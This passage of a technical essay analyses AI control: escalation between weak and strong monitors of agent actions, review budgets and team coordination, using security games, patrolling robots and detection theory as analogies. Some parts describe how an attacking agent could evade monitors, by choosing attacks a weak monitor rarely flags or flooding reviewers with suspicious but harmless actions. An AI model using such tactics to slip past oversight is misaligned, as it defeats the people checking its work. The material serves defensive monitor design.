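Now suppose that the flags never reach the strong monitor, which reads 50 actions picked at random. It then reads only one attack in twenty and confirms 4.5 percent of all attacks. The company has paid for the same reviews and confirms a tenth as many attacks. The table adds two ways to spend the budget on one kind of review:

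| Plan | Attacks flagged by a weak review | Attacks confirmed by a strong review | Flags nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review of everything, strong review of the flags | 50% | 45% | 0 |
| Weak review of everything, strong review of 50 random actions | 50% | 4.5% | about 48 |
| Strong review of 100 random actions | none | 9% | 0 |
| Two weak reviews of everything | 75% | none | about 98 |

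Two weak reviews flag the most attacks, but the company would then have to block about 98 harmless actions a day or pay someone to check them. Escalation, which means passing flagged actions to a stronger monitor, leaves only the stronger monitor's false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of what it reads, there would be two or three false alarms a day.

Escalation applies the unanimity rule, since both monitors have to flag an action, but it uses few resources because most actions never reach the strong monitor. A strong review of all 1,000 actions would take 20,000 units and, under the same rule, confirm the same 45 percent of attacks. The rule also limits how much a better strong monitor can help. A perfect one would raise the share of attacks confirmed only to 50 percent, while a weak monitor that flagged 60 percent of attacks would raise it to 54 percent. With a budget of 3,950 units,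 the company could give every action two weak reviews and send all 98 flagged actions to the strong monitor, which would confirm 67.5 percent of attacks.

The gain comes mainly from spending more on reviewing suspicious actions, which a uniform pool can also do. The price of one strong review buys twenty more weak ones. If their errors were independent, a company that blocked a flagged action when at least four of them raised an alarm would stop 99.9 percent of the flagged attacks, compared with the strong monitor's 90 percent, and only 1.6 percent of the flagged harmless actions. However, twenty reviews by one model are unlikely to be independent, and a strong monitor is worth its price if it catches attacks that the weak one repeatedly misses.

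An attacker who knows the weak monitor will choose the kind of attack it flags least often. If the weak monitor flags a share w of those attacks, escalation confirms 0.9w of them, while strong reviews of 100 random actions confirm 9 percent of attacks of any kind. Escalation is therefore better when w is above 10 percent. This threshold is low, since a monitor that flagged 5 percent of actions at random would flag 5 percent of each kind of attack. But if the weak monitor never flags some kind of sabotage, escalation alone never catches it, and the company would do better to spend its whole budget on random strong reviews.

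### Patrollers and defenders

In *Team Composition for Perimeter Defense with Patrollers and Defenders*, Shishika, Paulos and colleagues (2019) work out how many robots should look for intruders and how many should catch them. In their model, a radar shows everything that moves near a perimeter but can't tell intruders from harmless objects. Patrollers identify an intruder by getting close to it. All the defenders then know where it is and try to catch it before it reaches the perimeter. The intruders know where every robot is and how the team will behave.

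#### The largest safe gap

The patrollers follow one another at equal distances around a loop outside the perimeter. The intruder's top speed is 1, the patrollers' speed is v (at least 1), and a patroller can identify an intruder within distance r. We can find the largest gap d that no intruder can slip through by working from a moving patroller's point of view. The intruder then appears to drift backwards at speed v, and it can add its own movement at speed up to 1. The steepest angle φ at which its path can cross the patrol line therefore satisfies sin φ = 1/v.

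An intruder's best path passes midway between two patrollers, at a distance from each of

(d/2) × sin φ = d/(2v).

If this is less than r, the patrollers identify the intruder. The largest safe gap is therefore

d = 2rv.

Patrollers who stood still would have to be 2r apart for their ranges to just touch. Patrollers moving at three times the intruder's speed can be three times as far apart. To get through the narrowest possible gap, the intruder has to slant away from the patroller coming up behind it. If it ran straight for the perimeter, it would need a gap about 5 percent wider at this speed. Shishika and colleagues prove that the limit of 2rv also holds where the loop curves.

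#### From the gap to the team

If the perimeter has length 1, a loop at distance R from it has length 1 + 2πR, and N patrollers can guard a loop up to 2rvN long. Each extra patroller lets the team move the loop outwards by rv/π, so the team is sure to find intruders earlier, while they are farther from the perimeter.

If this distance is beyond a critical value, any defender can reach any intruder in time, so ten defenders can catch ten intruders, and finding them earlier brings no benefit. If the patrollers find intruders at half the critical distance, only about half the defenders can reach them in the worst case, when all the intruders arrive together at one point. The number of captures is then roughly the number of defenders multiplied by the detection distance as a fraction of the critical distance. As with escalation, a team that is weak at either finding or catching intruders does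 badly.

Suppose the robots move three times as fast as the intruders, identify them within 0.01 of the perimeter's length and catch them within 0.003. By these formulas, the smallest team that is sure to stop five intruders has 27 patrollers and 10 defenders. If every robot instead patrols and catches whatever comes within its reach, the team needs 57 robots, because the gaps have to fit the shorter catching range, but it stops any number of intruders. The divided team is smaller for up to 20 intruders, and the single-role team is smaller from 22 onwards. All the robots are identical, so dividing the work is the only reason the first team needs 20 fewer robots against five intruders.

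#### When abilities are uncertain

A robot's range and speed can depend on the weather or the type of intruder. In one example, Shishika and colleagues look for the smallest team that can stop five intruders in each of two scenarios, choosing from three types of robot. The smallest team has 53 patrollers of one type and 16 defenders of another. The third type has a higher average speed and a higher minimum speed than the chosen defenders, but the defenders are faster than the third type in the scenario where the patrollers slow down.

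The same thing can happen in code review. Suppose a weak monitor flags 80 percent of sabotage in one programming language and 40 percent in another. A strong monitor that catches 75 percent in both would confirm 60 and 30 percent. One that catches 55 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second would confirm 44 and 36 percent. The second strong monitor is the better choice against an attacker who can choose the language, because the lowest rate is 36 percent instead of 30. But a company that tested the monitors separately would choose the first, which has the higher average and the higher minimum.

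The best team can also switch between mixed and uniform as the task grows. In another example, the goal was to stop a given number of intruders on average over three scenarios. For 25 to 35 intruders, one type of robot did both the patrolling and the catching. For 35 to 60, a second type took over the catching. Above 60, the best team consisted entirely of a third type, and every robot did both jobs. Choosing types by their average abilities is quicker than comparing every combination, but in random tests it missed the best choice more often as the number of types and scenarios grew, and a wrong choice could make the team much larger than necessary.

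### Finding and catching with limited sight

Mathematicians study a similar problem as the game of cops and robbers. The players take turns moving between neighbouring points of a network, and the cops win when one of them lands on the robber. In the traditional game, everyone can see everyone else. *The Role of Visibility in Pursuit / Evasion Games* (2014), inspired by Isler and Karnad's work on information in pursuit, studies how much better cops do when they know where the robber is. In *Limited-visibility Cops and Robbers on Hamming graphs* (Jones and Kinnersley, 2025), the cops know where the robber is only when one of them is within a fixed distance of the robber, so one cop's sighting informs the whole team.

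Clarke, Cox and colleagues (2017), in *Limited Visibility Cops and Robber*, divide the chase into two phases, seeing the robber and capturing it. Either phase can need more cops, depending on the network. On a ring of four points, where cops can see neighbouring points, one cop can always bring the robber into view by stepping next to it. The robber then steps away to the opposite point, so catching it takes two cops.

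On a map of three long dead-end roads that meet at a junction, finding the robber is harder than catching it. One cop who could always see the robber would follow it to the end of a road. A single cop who can see only a short distance may search one road while the robber slips from the second into the third. A second cop standing at the junction prevents this. *Patrolling cop vs omniscient robber* reports a general result of this kind, that a lack of information alone can make an extra cop necessary even on networks where one fully informed cop always wins.

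The extra cop is necessary because the robber can predict the search. Researchers usually assume the robber knows everything the cops will do, as *Seeing is not believing in limited visibility cops and robbers* (2025) explains, so the cops never find it by luck. If the single cop instead picks a road at random each time it returns to the junction, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the robber's road and needs three tries on average. Better information, another cop and more time can therefore substitute for one another, as long as the robber can't foresee the random choices.

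#### Defenders who cannot see the intruder

In *Cooperative Target Defense under Communication and Sensing Constraints*, Maity and Pourghorban (2024) consider defenders who must all reach an intruder at the same moment, although only some can sense it. The defenders share their own positions with each other. Each one heads towards the teammates it hears from, and those who can sense the intruder also head towards it. The others reach the intruder by following their teammates, without ever learning where it is.

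Capture is certain if

(speed of the slowest defender) × √λ > (speed of the intruder) × √m,

where m is the number of defenders who can sense the intruder and λ measures how well the team is connected to it, directly or through teammates. (λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records who hears whom and who can sense the intruder.) For a team of four with links of equal strength, the condition works out as follows:

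| Who can sense the intruder | Links between defenders | Speed needed, relative to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four | any that connect the team | 2.00 |
| One | every pair | 2.19 |
| One, at the end of a chain | neighbours in the chain | 2.88 |

Going from four sensors to one raises the speed the defenders need by less than a tenth when they are well linked, but by 44 percent when they are linked in a chain. Maity and Pourghorban conclude that links between defenders matter more than extra sensing, and that a team with more sensors needs stronger links. The second conclusion rests on a looser form of the condition. Under the exact form, adding sensors to the fully linked team slightly lowers the speed it needs.

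The condition depends on the slowest defender because all the defenders have to arrive together. Equal speeds are therefore best for a given average speed, although giving only one defender a sensor does little harm. Differences between defenders can help or hurt a team, depending on what differs.

### Alarms that miss attacks

A strong monitor that depends on flags needs a plan for when there are none. *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) studies patrols that respond to alarms, which may not show which target is under attack. If every attack sets off an alarm, the patrols should wait at well-chosen posts until one sounds. An attacker who watches the patrols can strike when they are worst placed, so moving around while they wait only gives the attacker more positions to choose from.

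Earlier work found that a patrol still does best to wait for an alarm when the alarm misses few attacks. When it misses more, the patrol does better to keep making rounds until an alarm sounds. For example, suppose a waiting patrol stops every attack that sets off the alarm and none of the others. A moving patrol is sometimes too far away to respond in time, so it stops only 80 percent of the attacks that set off the alarm, but it also stops 40 percent of the silent ones. The two do equally well when the alarm misses a third of attacks.

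The weak monitor in the escalation example misses half of the attacks, but the strong one should still read flagged actions first if the attacker can't choose which attacks the weak monitor misses, because a flagged action is then 19 times as likely to be an attack as an unflagged one. Unlike a patrol, a reviewer doesn't have to be nearby to respond, so it loses less by checking other actions while it waits for a flag.

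The number of patrols needed also depends on the network. Basilico and colleagues look for the smallest number that can reach every target before an attack there succeeds. A computer can find this number quickly for a border or a set of docks, but for arbitrary maps it is hard even to approximate well.

Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) models an attacker who can strike several times and may use some strikes to draw the only patrol away from more valuable targets. In the escalation example, an agent could take harmless actions that look suspicious. With fifty extra flags a day, the strong monitor could read only half of all flags, and the share of attacks it confirms would fall from 45 to 22.5 percent.

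The defender also has to guess how many strikes to expect. De Nittis and Gatti show that a guess that is off by one, in either direction, can make the defender's result arbitrarily worse, measured as a ratio to the result of a correct guess. A ratio can exaggerate small losses, because it is enormous whenever the wrong plan protects almost nothing, even if the right plan protects little more. They therefore prefer to measure the difference between the two results, which they find grows with the size of the error.

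### Drones that warn poachers

A monitor that detects an attack can warn off the attacker as well as alert a stronger monitor. *Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors with Signaling for Security Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) models rangers and drones that protect wildlife. A drone can't stop a poacher, but it can call a ranger from a neighbouring area or flash its lights to warn the poacher off.

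In their example, eight equally valuable areas form a ring. The park gains 1 if it catches a poacher and loses 5 if the poacher succeeds. The poacher loses 1 if caught and gains 1.25 from success, and both get 0 if the poacher gives up. A single ranger who picks an area at random catches one poacher in eight. With four drones, the park covers the two nearest areas on each side of the ranger. The ranger can reach two of these four areas in time, so a poacher who meets a drone has an even chance of being caught. That poacher still expects to gain 0.125, and so goes ahead.

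Warnings change the poacher's decision even though the poacher knows how often they are false. The drone always gives a warning if a ranger is near, and gives one 80 percent of the time if no ranger is near. After a warning, the chance that a ranger is near is 5/9, and the poacher expects to gain exactly zero from staying. Xu and colleagues break this tie in the park's favour, so the poacher leaves. If the drone gave a warning every time, the chance would stay at one half and the poacher would ignore the warnings.

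| | Poacher succeeds | Poacher caught | Poacher leaves | Park's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranger | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | −4.25 |
| One ranger, four drones | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | −2.75 |
| One ranger, four drones with warnings | 42.5% | 12.5% | 45% | −2.00 |

With warnings, the park loses fewer animals but also catches fewer poachers. In a zero-sum game warnings would be useless, because an attacker leaves only when it expects to lose by staying, which is when the defender would want it to stay. They are also less useful against an AI agent that can wait and try again unnoticed, because in the model, an attacker who leaves does not return.

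Xu and colleagues also compared teams with the same budget, enough for seven rangers, in random games with 30 areas. Whether a ranger cost as much as three, five or seven drones, a suitable mix did better than seven rangers, but many drones with few rangers did badly. In another test, four rangers and ten drones did better than six rangers, which cost the same, whether or not the drones gave warnings. The drones in these tests never missed a poacher.

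#### Drones that miss poachers

Bondi, Oh and colleagues drop that assumption in *To Signal or Not To Signal* (2020). They worked with an organisation that flies drones with thermal cameras over South African parks at night, where trees can hide people from the camera. In their model, a drone misses a poacher with a set probability, and a ranger who receives no alert can still check a nearby area.

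The simulated parks had ten areas, one ranger and three drones. As the miss rate rose from 0 to 90 percent, the park's payoff fell by 12 percent if the plan allowed for misses and by 210 percent if it didn't. A payoff can fall by more than 100 percent because it can become negative. A plan that ignored misses left drones without backup, and poachers exploited this. The best area for a poacher had a drone 68 percent of the time under such a plan, compared with 19 percent under a plan that allowed for misses.

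Under the better plan, the ranger often checked important areas when the drones had reported nothing. The drones also gave warnings even when they had seen nobody, since poachers can't tell whether a drone has seen them. When the estimated miss rate was off by 10 or 20 percentage points, the payoff usually changed by no more than 5 or 6 percent.

Buying extra drones was better than adding a ranger when the miss rate was 30 percent, but adding a ranger was better at 80 percent. In a simulation based on a real park, with a miss rate of 30 percent, three drones helped when the plan allowed for misses. When it didn't, the park did worse than with no drones. A company could make the same mistake if it treats a lack of alerts from a weak monitor as proof of safety.

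These models leave out false alarms, the main cost in the escalation example. Bondi and colleagues reason that people can check the video when a drone reports a poacher, and a ranger in their model can respond at no cost. The strong reviewer in the escalation example has to spend 20 units on every flag, right or wrong, so these results are little help in estimating how many flags a company can afford.

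### How many monitors need the sensor

If only some members of a team respond to a threat, the others may not need the equipment to detect it. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Robot Environmental Monitoring for Resolving Time-Conflicting Tasks*, York, Madin and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of 6 to 20 robots patrolling a building in which a hidden device starts to send a radio signal. Searchers leave their rounds to find the device, while patrollers continue patrolling. More searchers usually find it sooner, but other rooms then go unvisited for longer.

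In one set of tests, only the searchers carried the radio sensor, and teams with sensors on half their robots balanced the two tasks about as well as teams with sensors on every robot. When York and colleagues repeatedly resampled their results to check this, the half-equipped team had the best balance in 37 percent of the samples and the fully equipped team in 39 percent.

This held for only one of three search methods, in which each robot turns back when the signal weakens and needs no messages from the others. With the other two, in which robots share their readings, the best balance usually came from teams made up mostly or entirely of searchers. Halving the number of sensors therefore saves money only with a suitable search method.

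Patrollers also helped the search by carrying readings to robots that had become isolated. When robots that relied on shared readings all had sensors but could communicate over only 2.5 metres, teams with a minority of patrollers found the device in 99 percent of runs, compared with 77 percent for teams of only searchers. The searchers tended to gather where the signal seemed strongest and lose touch with the rest, while the patrollers kept moving through the building.

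## Acting together without communicating

Monitors must communicate to escalate, but they may not be able to send messages while they work, for example because they all read their changes at the same moment or because an attacker could intercept them. They can still agree on a plan beforehand, and the kind of plan they can agree on affects how well the team performs.

### Three levels of contact

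In an adversarial team game, several players with the same payoff, such as a company's reviewers, play a zero-sum game against one adversary. Game theorists distinguish three levels of contact between the members:

- **No contact.** The members can settle in advance how likely each of them is to take each action, but each makes its own random draw. The most they can guarantee is the value of the team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept that von Stengel and Koller introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997).
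- **A shared random plan.** The members make one secret draw before the game that tells each of them what to do, and then have no further contact. The best such plan is the team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device.
- **Communication during play.** The members can also tell each other privately what they see as the game unfolds. The best plan is then the team-maxmin equilibrium with a communication device.

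Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, compares the shared random plan to a set of sealed envelopes. Each envelope contains instructions for every member, and the team picks one at random just before the game. The members can do this without meeting if each feeds the time from a common clock into the same random number generator. An attacker can also read a clock, so monitors using this method would also need a secret key.

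The members must also have the same goal. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) explains that a coordinated team counts as a single player only because its members have identical payoffs.

### Two guards and three targets

Suppose two guards protect three equally valuable targets. Each guard stops any attack on the target where it stands, so a second guard there adds nothing, as in the basic security game. The attacker knows how likely each guard is to be at each target, but not where the guards actually are, so it attacks the target most likely to be unguarded.

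The guards share three plans, each of which leaves a different target empty, and all follow the same one, chosen at random with equal probability. Each target then has a guard with probability 2/3.

Without a shared draw, the guards sometimes pick the same target. If each guard picks each target with probability 1/3, a given target is unguarded with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and guarded with probability 5/9, or about 0.556.

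The guards can do better by taking different roles. Let one divide its time between targets 1 and 3, and the other between targets 2 and 3. If each spends a share p of its time at the target that only it visits, targets 1 and 2 have a guard with probability p. Target 3 is empty only when both guards are elsewhere, which has probability p². The three targets are equally safe when

p = 1 − p², so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

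This example comes from *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues. In the paper, each guard can reach only two of the targets. Letting the guards go anywhere would not help, since no pair of independent plans guarantees every target more than a 0.618 chance of being covered. Different roles therefore recover a little over half of what the guards lose by not sharing a random draw, even though the guards are equally strong. With different roles, the guards can choose the same target only at target 3, which happens about 15 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.

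#### Guards of unequal strength

Now replace the guards with monitors that can miss an attack. One pair catches 60 percent each, and the other catches 90 and 30 percent. If both monitors read the same change, one alarm is enough. The chance of catching an attack on the least protected of the three targets is:

| | 60% and 60% | 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random plan | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Independent draws, best roles | 38.5% | 38.8% |
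| Independent draws, each target equally likely | 36.0% | 37.0% |

With a shared random draw, the two monitors never check the same thing, so only their total strength matters. When both do check the same thing, the unequal pair catches 93 percent of attacks and the equal pair catches 84 percent. A mix usually has this advantage when one alarm is enough.

The mix therefore has a small advantage when the monitors can't coordinate. Giving the equal pair different roles adds 2.5 points, while making the monitors unequal in strength adds at most one point. The best independent plan for the unequal pair also relies on roles. The weak monitor always reads the same target, and the strong one reads that target 14 percent of the time and splits the rest of its time equally between the other two.

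### When every member has to be in the right place

How much a team loses by drawing independently depends heavily on what it needs to succeed. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) measures this loss by the "price of uncorrelation", the team's value with a shared draw divided by its value without one. For the two guards, it is 0.667/0.618, or about 1.08.

Suppose instead that the guards can stop the attacker only if both are at the right target. With a shared random draw, they always go to the same target and succeed a third of the time, while guards who choose independently succeed at most a ninth of the time. The advantage of a shared draw therefore rises to a factor of 3. Giving the guards different roles no longer helps, because an attacker is safe at any target that one of them never visits.

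The worst case in Basilico and colleagues' paper is a larger version of this game. Each of n players, including the adversary, picks one of m actions, and the team wins only if all n choices match. The team wins with probability 1/m if it has a shared draw and 1/m^(n − 1) if it doesn't, so a shared draw makes winning m^(n − 2) times as likely. Three monitors facing an attacker who can choose among ten places would win 10 percent of the time with a shared draw and 0.1 percent without one, a factor of 100.

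A team's coordinated value is at most m^(n − 2) times the best value it can get by acting independently. To prove this, Basilico and colleagues turn any coordinated plan into an independent one. One member keeps the action probabilities it had in the coordinated plan, and each of the others chooses with equal probability among the actions it used there. The team then keeps at least 1/m^(n − 2) of its coordinated value.

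The price is also much lower when an adversary can only slow the team down. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a game in which a team sends traffic across a road network while interceptors add costs to some of the roads. With ten separate roads, three travellers, one interceptor and a team that minimises its total cost, the price is 2.7, compared with 100 in the matching game. In another version, where the cost depends on the slowest traveller, the team always has a best independent plan in which everyone uses the same odds. Different roles are therefore useful mainly when members need to avoid duplicating each other's work.

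Even without a shared draw, the members have to choose their odds together. Farina describes a game in which two teammates and an opponent each show a coin, and the team wins if all three match. If both teammates always show heads and the opponent always shows tails, the team never wins, and neither teammate can change that alone. If the teammates agree to toss their coins independently, they win a quarter of the time, which rises to half if they both show the result of a single shared toss.

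The order of play also matters for a team without a shared draw. If the opponent had to commit to its odds first, the teammates could win half the time by both showing the side the opponent favours. Von Neumann's theorem that it makes no difference who commits first does not hold for teams whose members randomise independently. Monitors facing attackers with fixed habits can learn those habits and take fixed posts, so they need a shared draw less.

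### Agencies that share a port

Jiang and colleagues study the same loss in security games and call the ratio the price of miscoordination. They had in mind places such as the port of New York, where the Coast Guard and several police departments schedule their boats separately.

When all targets are equally valuable, coordination improves coverage by a factor of at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so independent guards can keep at least 63 percent of the coverage that coordinated ones would provide. To do this, each guard keeps the odds it had in the coordinated plan but makes its own draw. For example, if ten guards take turns at a target, each is there 10 percent of the time and the target is never empty. If they draw independently, at least one guard is there 1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent of the time. With more guards, this figure falls towards 63 percent. In a long row of equally valuable targets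 where each guard can reach only two neighbours, coordination improves coverage by a factor of at least 4/3, so independent guards lose at least a quarter of the coverage.

When targets differ, the loss from not having a shared random draw has no upper limit. Suppose three targets stand in a row, and the middle one is so attractive to attackers that it must always be guarded. One guard can reach the left and middle targets, and the other can reach the middle and right ones. With a shared draw, they take turns in the middle, so each outer target is guarded half the time. Without it, one guard must always stay in the middle, and an attacker can always strike the outer target that guard leaves empty. The more the defenders gain from guarding that target, the greater the loss.

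This extreme case depends on the guards' limited reach. If each guard could go anywhere, one could stay in the middle while the other alternated between the ends, and they would not need a shared draw. Reviewers who each know only part of a codebase may therefore need coordination more than generalists do.

#### Planning one after another

Agencies can lose even more if each plans as if it were alone or as if only the agencies that planned before it existed. Suppose two guards protect 18 equal targets, and each guard has its own group of nine. At any time, a guard can cover either its whole group or one target in the other group. If each guard covered its own group, every target would always be guarded. But a guard that plans alone has to protect all 18 targets, so it splits its time evenly among its ten options and covers each target 10 percent of the time. The guard that plans next does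 the same, so each target is guarded only 19 percent of the time.

A company risks the same mistake if it tunes each monitor to do well alone and then runs them together.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated two agencies with one boat each on a map of Boston's port. They drew the targets' values at random 100 times for each limit on the length of a patrol. The table gives the highest average ratio of coordinated to uncoordinated value at any limit:

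| Values of the targets | Independent draws, odds chosen together | Agencies plan one after another, worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Very unequal | 1.43 | 3.35 |

A ratio of 1.43 means the agencies lose 30 percent of the coordinated value, and 3.35 means they lose 70 percent. The losses were small for short patrols, when the boats rarely reached the same targets, and fell again once patrols were long enough for the boats to cover most of the port. The agencies avoided much of the loss by choosing the odds together, even when each made its own draw.

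### Communication during play

A shared random draw helps team members choose the same action or different ones, but it can't pass on what one of them sees. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) gives the example of a team that includes a spy. The adversary picks one of m actions, and the spy sees which but can't act. The team wins only if every other member picks the adversary's action.

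With ten actions and two members besides the spy, the team's chance of winning is:

| Contact | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Communication during play | 100% |
| A shared random plan | 10% |
| None | 1% |

Without a channel the spy adds nothing, like a weak monitor whose flags never reach the strong one.

The worst-case losses grow with L, the number of ways the game can end. In the games that Celli and Gatti construct, a team that communicates during play can score up to L/2 times as much as a team with no contact, and up to √L times as much as a team with only a shared plan. They also generated random games with two actions at each decision. With three players and 2,048 possible endings, the average ratio for a shared plan was below 2 in the random games, compared with a worst case above 45. The losses tended to be larger when the players could see less of what had happened.

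#### Messages that the attacker can read

A shared secret can protect messages on an open channel. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one team member learns whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails and makes a public announcement. A teammate and the opponent then guess the coin's side, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

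Without a shared secret, the opponent learns everything from the announcement that the teammate does, and the team wins at most a quarter of the time. But the teammates can secretly toss another coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed. The teammate then always guesses correctly, while the opponent is right half the time, so the team wins half the time. Monitors that have to write their findings in a log the agents can read could use a secret key in the same way.

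#### Contact makes planning easier

More communication also makes the best plan easier to compute. Celli and Gatti prove that a computer can find it quickly when team members can communicate during play, because the team behaves like one well-informed player. With only a shared draw, the problem is NP-hard, although the team never needs to draw from more joint plans than the adversary has possible sequences of moves.

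When teammates have no contact, finding even an approximate team-maxmin equilibrium is hard. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient method for approximating an ordinary Nash equilibrium instead. That may be a poor substitute, since the teammates who always show heads in the coin game can also be stuck in a Nash equilibrium. Existing methods of this kind cover only one adversary, as Sabbadin and Vinyals note, so they don't directly apply to several independent attackers.

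### Why worst cases and simulations disagree

Basilico and colleagues computed the price of uncorrelation in random games with three to five players. On average it was close to 1. With three players it settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, even though the worst case for three players with 100 actions each is 100.

Much of this difference arises because each payoff in the generated games was a random number between 0 and 1. In a large game of this kind, a team that chooses its actions at random gets about 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. No plan can earn more than 1, so a shared draw can hardly more than double the team's payoff. In the matching game, by contrast, almost every combination of actions earns the team nothing. Games with more structure can also behave differently from random ones. In a class based on firms that compete on price, a shared draw seemed to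 matter more as the number of actions increased.

A worst-case bound is useful to a company that knows only the general form of its problem. If all targets are equally valuable and one monitor per target is enough, independent monitors will achieve at least 63 percent of the coordinated coverage, however many there are. When targets differ in value, the worst-case loss is unlimited, so no such guarantee is possible in general, but this is no reason to expect a large loss in a particular company.

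The simulations show typical results for the games their designers chose. The Boston results come from a setting closer to monitoring than games with random payoffs, but they cover only one map with two boats. Jiang and colleagues also modelled their "very unequal" values on the example with an unlimited price, so the 30 percent loss comes from a deliberately difficult case.

These prices are also ratios, which can exaggerate small losses, as they do in De Nittis and Gatti's patrolling games. In the matching game, the price of 100 corresponds to a loss of only 9.9 percentage points. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) measure the loss as a difference instead, and find that in the worst case it still grows with the size of the team. A company with a few monitors and targets can calculate both values for its own case, as in the three-target example, so it doesn't have to rely on either kind of general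 result.

### Copies without a shared memory

A team whose members can't communicate is much like a single player with imperfect memory. Uncoordinated guards, for example, resemble one defender who posts them one at a time and forgets each decision before making the next. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff when it remembers everything it once knew, divided by its payoff with imperfect memory. Because of the resemblance, the paper treats the prices of uncorrelation and miscoordination as special cases of the value of recall. Conversely, Carminati and colleagues prove that every two-player zero-sum game with imperfect memory has an equivalent team game.

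When full memory is impractical, a player may be able to keep only some of what it learns. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the most useful part to keep is NP-hard, even for a player with no opponent. A company that can pass only a few facts between its monitors faces a similar choice.

The comparison fits AI monitors well because a company can run one model in many separate sessions that don't share memory. Suppose two sessions each have time to read one of three equally sensitive changes. If both receive the same instructions and pick at random, each change gets a review with probability 0.556. Without using a second or stronger model, the company can raise this to 0.618 by giving the sessions different roles, or to 0.667 by giving both the same secret random number and instructions for using it.

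## Sharing verdicts, scores or evidence

Monitors that have looked at the same change can send the company a bare verdict, a score that shows how suspicious they are, or the evidence itself. In the 1980s, engineers began to work out how useful such messages are for networks of radar stations that could not send all their raw data to one place. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) reviews decentralised detection, the field that grew out of this problem.

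In the basic model, each sensor makes its own noisy observation and sends one of a few possible messages to a fusion centre. The centre decides which of several hypotheses is true, for example whether a change is harmful or harmless. The sensors are equally good, and their errors are independent.

### Two monitors with one bit each

A sensor can summarise its observation as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that observation is if the change is harmful than if it is harmless. Tsitsiklis's survey *Decentralized Detection* shows that with two hypotheses and independent evidence, the best each sensor can do is compare this ratio with a threshold. The threshold that is best for the team may make a sensor's message a poor verdict on its own.

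Suppose half of all changes are harmful, and two monitors can each only flag a change or pass it. A harmless change looks clean to a monitor 80 percent of the time and odd 20 percent of the time. A harmful change is equally likely to look clean, odd or alarming. A strict monitor flags anything that looks odd or alarming, while a lenient one flags only what looks alarming.

| Two monitors | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong decisions |
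|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 89% | 36% | 23.6% |
| Both lenient | 56% | 0% | 22.2% |
| One strict, one lenient | 78% | 20% | 21.1% |
| Both report what they saw | 67% | 4% | 18.7% |

In the first three rows, the company's best rule is to block a change if either monitor flags it. The probabilities come from an example in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1988), which shows that two equally good sensors may need different rules. This difference in rules is a role difference, since the two monitors' observations are equally good.

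Having the monitors report what they saw helps more than giving them different rules. The company can then block a change that looks odd to both monitors and pass one that looks odd to one and clean to the other, which it can't do with flags alone. A three-level score would work just as well here, because each monitor has only three possible observations.

The company also has to know which monitor follows which rule. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, give an extreme example in which one sensor always reports the truth and the other answers at random. A centre that knows which sensor is truthful is never wrong. If it doesn't know, it has to guess whenever the two disagree, which is half the time, so it is wrong in a quarter of cases.

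### Many monitors, one rule

A team's probability of error falls roughly as e^(−cN), where N is the number of sensors and c is the error exponent. Cutting that probability to a tenth takes about 23 more sensors if c is 0.1 and about 12 if c is 0.2.

Tsitsiklis proved that with two hypotheses, the team can reach the best possible exponent when every sensor uses the same rule. The proof measures how much a sensor's message d contributes by

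c(s) = −log Σ P(d if harmless)^(1−s) × P(d if harmful)^s,

where the sum runs over all possible messages and s is a number between 0 and 1. The team's exponent is the average of its members' contributions, at the value of s where this average is largest. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the team loses nothing if everyone copies the member who contributes most at that value of s.

Tsitsiklis points out that the theorem also applies to buying equipment. Someone buying very many unreliable fault detectors, with a choice of types that have different error rates, should buy copies of a single best type. Chamberland and Veeravalli extend this to a fixed budget. For each type of sensor, they divide the largest value of c(s), known as the Chernoff information, by the sensor's cost. A buyer with a large budget should spend all of it on the type with the highest ratio.

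The table compares the code reviewers from the opening example in this way. It assumes that each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless changes and that the company combines their verdicts in the best way. The last column is the average of the pool's miss rate and false alarm rate.

| Kind of review | Cost | Information | Information per cent | Error with 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 cent | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3.1% |
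| Middling | 2 cents | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.7% |
| Strong | 4 cents | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.8% |

Strong reviews are the best value. Weak reviews looked slightly better under the "any alarm" rule, but that comparison counted only misses. A mixed pool of two strong and four weak reviews also costs 12 cents and has an error of 2.2 percent, which is worse than three strong reviews but better than either of the other uniform pools.

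Harmful changes are rare, so a company may prefer to hold its false alarm rate constant and minimise misses. Chamberland and Veeravalli give a different measure for this case, the relative entropy per unit of cost. It ranks the reviews in the same order, with 0.50 for strong, 0.41 for weak and 0.35 for middling.

#### How large is large?

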